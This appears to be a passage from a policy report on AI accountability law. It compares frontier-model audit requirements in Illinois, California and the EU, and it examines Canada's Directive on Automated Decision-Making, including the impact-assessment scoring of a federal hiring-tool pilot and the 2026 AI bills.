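This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company's lawyers may advise it to remove every number from its framework, since a vague commitment is harder to break. The Illinois law partly limits this by requiring the framework to describe how the company defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so an auditor could object if developer B had none. But the company decides where to set the thresholds and can change them later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

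Checking whether companies keep their promises is still useful, because a company under pressure to release a model before its competitors may be tempted to skip a test, and outsiders would otherwise have no way of knowing. Published frameworks also let researchers and customers compare companies and criticise the weak ones. Legislators also had no agreed limit to write into law. A committee analysis of SB 53 stated that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for the developers' plans.

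An auditor can give an opinion on whether a company's limits are sensible even without an agreed limit. The EU's Code already requires a review of whether a company's framework is adequate and whether the company follows it, but the company conducts that review itself. Illinois requires an independent auditor, but only to assess compliance. A better law would have the independent auditor assess both adequacy and compliance. Developer B would then have to publish an expert's opinion that its framework was too weak.

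### Proposals for deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues propose a version of frontier AI auditing in which auditors would verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. The auditors would choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. The audits would also include models that a company uses only internally, since these can cause harm too.

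The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. The second level requires more confidential information and a broader examination of the company, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. Illinois does not specify a level, so two auditors there could do very different amounts of work and sign similar reports.

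Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping auditors honest through accreditation, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They would also create a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of US public companies. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, and automated monitoring would cover the time between full audits.

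The case for such deep access is disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that full access to a developer's entire process is often unnecessary and that auditors who want to audit many systems cannot tailor a method to each one. This is persuasive for the thousands of companies that sell ordinary AI products, but less so for frontier models, because only a few companies build them and a single failure could do great harm.

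The shortage of auditors is a more serious obstacle. California's committee thought the profession would need until 2030, and Illinois has allowed less than half that time. If demand grows faster than expertise, companies may get the box-ticking that Brundage and colleagues warn against. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain business from it. They know the work well, but legislators should ask others about the cost.

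Federal legislators have circulated a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act", under which the US government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations" that large developers would hire for their audits. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Licensing would address a weakness of the Illinois law, under which no authority approves an auditor in advance. Auditors would also have a reason to resist pressure from clients if they could lose their licences for careless work.

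A federal law could also replace the state ones. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own, but only if those rules include equivalent independent audits. Congress could override that condition by pre-empting state AI laws, as the White House was urging in March 2026. If it did so without requiring audits itself, the Illinois requirement could end before any audits began.

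## Canada's rules without AIDA

AIDA would have exempted federal departments, but they already had binding rules. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government operations, launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 4 March 2019, a month before the EU's ethics guidelines appeared. New systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the timeline in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board amended the Directive in 2021, 2023 and June 2025.

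The Directive is a government policy, not a law, and it binds only departments. It would affect the vendor of the applicant-ranking model only if a department wanted to buy the product. AIDA has no direct replacement for private employers, although in 2026 the government announced a strategy and two bills that cover some of the same issues.

### Which systems the Directive covers

The Directive applies to about 97 institutions and to systems that make or support "administrative decisions", which are decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives appointments to the public service as an example, and lists AI résumé-screening tools among the systems covered. The Directive applies even if an official makes the final decision, so a department could not avoid the rules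 by leaving that decision to a person, as a New York employer can.

A pilot also counts if its results affect real people, but laboratory experiments do not. The main exclusions are the Canada Revenue Agency, the Canadian Armed Forces, national security systems, and systems that a department acquired before April 2020 and has not significantly modified since. Excluding the Canada Revenue Agency leaves a large gap, because it makes decisions about most adults in the country.

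A significant modification calls for a new assessment, but retraining a model counts as one only if it significantly affects how the system analyses data or functions. A department could therefore retrain the ranking model every year without doing a new assessment, although it must still review its existing one on a schedule.

### How the questionnaire produces an impact level

Before using a system, a department has to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that scores each answer. The current edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

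| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The points for risk make up the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from the raw score:

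*current score = raw score, if mitigation points < 80% of the maximum*

*current score = 0.85 × raw score, otherwise*

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the impact level. Level 1 covers scores up to 25%, Level 2 covers 26% to 50%, Level 3 covers 51% to 75%, and Level 4 covers 76% and above.

The deduction is all or nothing, so under the current edition a department with 61 mitigation points gets none and one with 62 gets the full 15%. The deduction changes the level only for systems a little above a boundary. To fall from Level 2 to Level 1, a system needs a raw percentage of no more than about 29%, because 0.85 × 29.4% is 25%. Good mitigation sensibly can't turn a very risky system into a Level 1 system, but near a boundary a single point can decide how much scrutiny a system receives.

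The instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department does not know the answer to a question is hard to defend. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns no points, but it has the opposite effect for risk questions, where a department that has not investigated a danger may get a lower risk score than one that has.

### What each level requires

At every level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes, consult their lawyers, tell people how to challenge a decision, and publish the completed assessment on the government's open-data portal. Other duties depend on the level. The table combines the current rules on peer review with the main duties from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The 2025 amendments may have changed some of those 2023 duties.

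| Level | Peer review | Other duties in the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A published, general explanation of common decisions |
| 2 | At least one expert | A plain-language notice that the department uses the system, and an analysis of its effects by gender and other characteristics |
| 3 | At least one expert | As for Level 2, plus a human final decision, published details of the system, and approval by the department's most senior official |
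| 4 | At least two experts, with separate reports | As for Level 3, but with approval by the Treasury Board |

Peer review is the closest the Directive comes to a routine outside audit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a reviewer normally needs at least five years' relevant experience and must first check that the department has answered the questionnaire correctly. The reviewer then examines the data, fairness, privacy, security and the model, and reports major and minor problems. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system launches.

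The review has limits. The department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work, which the guide treats as a possible conflict of interest. Reviewers assess the department's evidence "without necessarily replicating the outputs", and they see the model only "where possible". If they find a major problem, their report and the department's reply go to the senior official in charge of the programme, who can still go ahead. However, the public can read the criticism, whereas the AI Act does not provide this access for a hiring tool.

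A more basic weakness is that systems need outside review only at Level 2 and above. If a department scores its own system at Level 1, no independent expert has to check whether that score is too low.

### A hiring tool that narrowly avoided peer review

The Treasury Board Secretariat, the department that maintains the questionnaire, has completed it for a hiring tool. Its human resources division planned to pilot Knockri, a commercial product that scores recorded interviews, on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. The software transcribes each answer, identifies the work-related behaviour the candidate describes, and compares it with a list of behaviours wanted for the job.

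The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the pilot record 33 risk points and 37 mitigation points. The pilot used an older questionnaire. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives its maximums as 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, so the calculation runs as follows:

1. The threshold for the deduction is 80% of 46, or 36.8 points. The pilot had 37, so it qualified.
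2. The current score is 0.85 × 33, or 28.
3. As a share of the maximum, this is 28 ÷ 126, or 22%, which is Level 1.

If the pilot had earned one fewer mitigation point, it would not have qualified for the deduction. Its score would have been 33 ÷ 126, or 26%, which is Level 2. The division would then have had to obtain a peer review, analyze the effects on different groups, and notify candidates.

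Several of the answers were open to dispute. The division took a point for undertaking a privacy impact assessment, but it gave an estimated completion date of April 2024, so the assessment was apparently unfinished. Without that point, the pilot would have been at Level 2. The division also answered that the system would not use personal information as input, but the input was recordings of candidates' voices, which the division described as personal information elsewhere in the same document.

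The points also barely reflect what a biased score could do to a candidate. Sixteen of the 33 came from questions about data, four of them because the software would connect to other IT systems. The division chose "little to no impact" for candidates' rights, equality, health and economic interests, which added one point each. It justified the answer on economic interests by reasoning that the number of job openings would stay the same whichever selection method it used. This is true of any hiring tool, including one that never selects women, so it is not evidence that the effect on a particular candidate is small.

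The division planned more safeguards than Level 1 required. Candidates could choose an in-person assessment instead, a human resources adviser would look at everyone regardless of score, and staff would compare the software's scores with human ratings. They would also look for differences between demographic groups "when technically feasible". The division judged algorithmic bias a minimal concern, relying on research from the vendor that showed equal performance across groups. It was not required to have a peer reviewer, who could have examined that research.

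A system can score low without the deduction. Another of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a system that helps to prioritise claims, records 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The mitigation points were too few for a deduction, but the system was at Level 1 without one.

### If a department bought the ranking model

The newer questionnaire would make it harder to overlook bias. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) added or expanded questions on whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination, whether any variable could stand in for a protected characteristic, and whether the department has assessed how well the system performs for people of different genders, ages, races and disabilities. A department that finds a difference must describe it and say whether it is justified.

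Suppose a department tests the ranking model and finds that women reach the top fifth of the list 60% as often as men. It would have to disclose that it found a difference, but the wording sets no acceptable ratio. The department could explain why the difference was justified and continue. This is still better than a private self-assessment with the EU's ALTAI list, because the answers affect the department's other duties and anyone can read them.

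Separate guidance on federal hiring would cause the vendor more trouble. Under the Government of Canada's *Artificial intelligence in the hiring process*, managers may use AI to rank candidates only if they can explain what criteria or data the tool used, what result it gave for each candidate and how they used that result. The guide's examples of inappropriate use include a tool that ranks résumés by opaque criteria, such as "biased historical data models", and gives scores that recruiters cannot interpret. The vendor's ranking model comes close to this description because it was trained on recruiters' past invitations. A careful manager would not buy it until the vendor could explain the scores.

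Under the 2023 text of the Directive, a department that licenses proprietary software must also keep the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to authorise outsiders to do so. The department does not need to suspect a breach, but it must protect the vendor's secrets. AIDA would have given an official similar access to private companies' products, but only on reasonable grounds.

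### How much departments publish

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a public AI Register on 28 November 2025. The register lists more than 400 systems at over 40 institutions. Many of them, such as translation tools or research software, do not help make decisions about people, so the total is not a count of completed or missing assessments.

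To compile the register, however, officials drew on access-to-information requests, answers to questions in Parliament and inventories of personal data, as well as published assessments. The assessments alone could not have shown the public where the government was using AI. Even a complete set would leave out the excluded institutions and every system outside the Directive.

The register is an early version, and from January to March 2026 the government asked the public how to improve it. In June, the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promised a report on the responses that autumn. The next version would be more useful if it showed, for each system, whether the Directive applies and where to find the assessment. Readers could then tell a department that had no duty to publish from one that had neglected its duty, which they cannot do with New York's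 hiring audits.

Enforcement stays within the government. The Secretariat oversees compliance, and the Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure that federal financial law allows. During the review that led to the 2025 amendments, the Government of Canada considered requiring a senior official in each department to sign a yearly compliance report, with a public summary. Signing would give that official a personal reason to check the answers, but it would not replace an independent check because the same official would be responsible for the programme.

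### The voluntary code for generative AI

Private companies have no equivalent of the Directive. In September 2023, while AIDA was before the House of Commons committee, the industry department published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI systems. Its commitments cover accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, and validity and robustness. Developers of systems for public use also commit to several safeguards against harm, including third-party audits before release.

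As written, this goes further than AIDA, which required no routine outside audit of hiring tools. But signing is voluntary, and the code has no regulator or penalties. The government meant it to cover the period before AIDA took effect, but the bill never passed. The code would not apply to the ranking model in any case, because the model produces a score rather than text or images.

### What the government proposed in 2026

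On 4 June 2026 the government released a national strategy, AI for All. It includes a Trusted AI Certification programme and money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a research body that the government founded in 2024. Neither imposes a duty on the vendor. The certificate could still matter commercially if employers began to ask for it. Its value to applicants would depend on whether the certifier tests the product or, as under ISO/IEC 42001, examines only the vendor's procedures.

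Two bills would create binding duties if Parliament passes them. Bill C-36, on privacy, would require companies to explain automated decisions and would give a commission the power to audit. Bill C-34, on online safety, includes chatbots. It would do little for an applicant rejected by a ranking model, because the harm comes from a score the applicant never sees rather than from a conversation. The government also consulted the public on AI transparency from July to September 2026, which could lead to new rules.

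The table compares AIDA, as the government proposed to amend it in 2023, with these measures.

| AIDA's provision for the ranking model | What the 2026 measures would restore |
|---|---|
| The vendor assesses adverse impacts before release | No general duty |
| The vendor mitigates the risk of biased output and tests whether the measures work | No general duty, though a certificate might cover this |
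| The vendor supplies an operating manual and builds in human oversight | No general duty |
| The employer publishes a description of the system | Partly: C-36 would require explanations of automated decisions |
| Both companies keep a written accountability framework | No general duty for AI |
| A commissioner can audit either company on reasonable grounds | Partly: C-36 would let a commission audit, but under privacy law |
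| The minister can order the withdrawal of a system that breaks AIDA | No equivalent power over AI systems in general |

The bills would therefore bring back some scrutiny after a decision but not the work that AIDA required before release. An explanation may help an applicant whose file contains another person's alleged offence, since the mistake might appear among the reasons. It is much less useful for detecting bias. A woman could learn that the model gave her a low score for a gap in employment, but only a comparison of many applicants would reveal that it treats men's gaps more leniently.

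A privacy audit could fill some of that gap if the commission had the authority and staff to examine how a model uses personal information. But if privacy law requires only that a company explain its decisions and protect its data, a vendor whose model has an impact ratio of 0.6 might still pass the audit.

Two provincial laws already give some job applicants more information, though neither requires a bias audit. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. Quebec's privacy law requires companies to tell people when a decision about them was fully automated and, on request, to explain the main reasons for it. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice could avoid the Quebec requirement, but not the Ontario one.

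### Targeted laws or a general one

The government had signalled the change of approach a year earlier. In June 2025, a month after becoming Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon said he would emphasize regulation less and the economic benefits of AI more. There is also a practical case for targeted laws. AIDA tried to cover hiring, policing, health care and social media with one set of duties, and critics spent more than two years arguing about what those duties meant. A bill about one problem can be more exact, and it allows Parliament to deal with chatbots and privacy separately, whereas in 2024 a dispute over a privacy tribunal kept the committee from reaching AIDA.

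This argument is strongest for harms that have their own law, and hiring has none. The federal government could have proposed a short bill requiring bias tests for employment software, as targeted as a bill on chatbots, but neither C-34 nor C-36 is such a bill. The provinces' authority over most workplaces is a real obstacle to federal rules for employers, but less of one to rules for a vendor that sells the same software across provincial borders. AIDA would have covered the ranking model through rules for its vendor.

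Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, expects that C-36 will not make automated decisions more transparent before 2030. If he is right, applicants will have waited more than nine years since November 2020, when the government proposed a right to explanations of automated decisions in Bill C-11, the privacy reform that Bill C-27 later revived. By then, the EU's duties for hiring tools should have applied for two years, and a Canadian vendor that sells in Europe would already have the test reports and technical file that no Canadian law requires.
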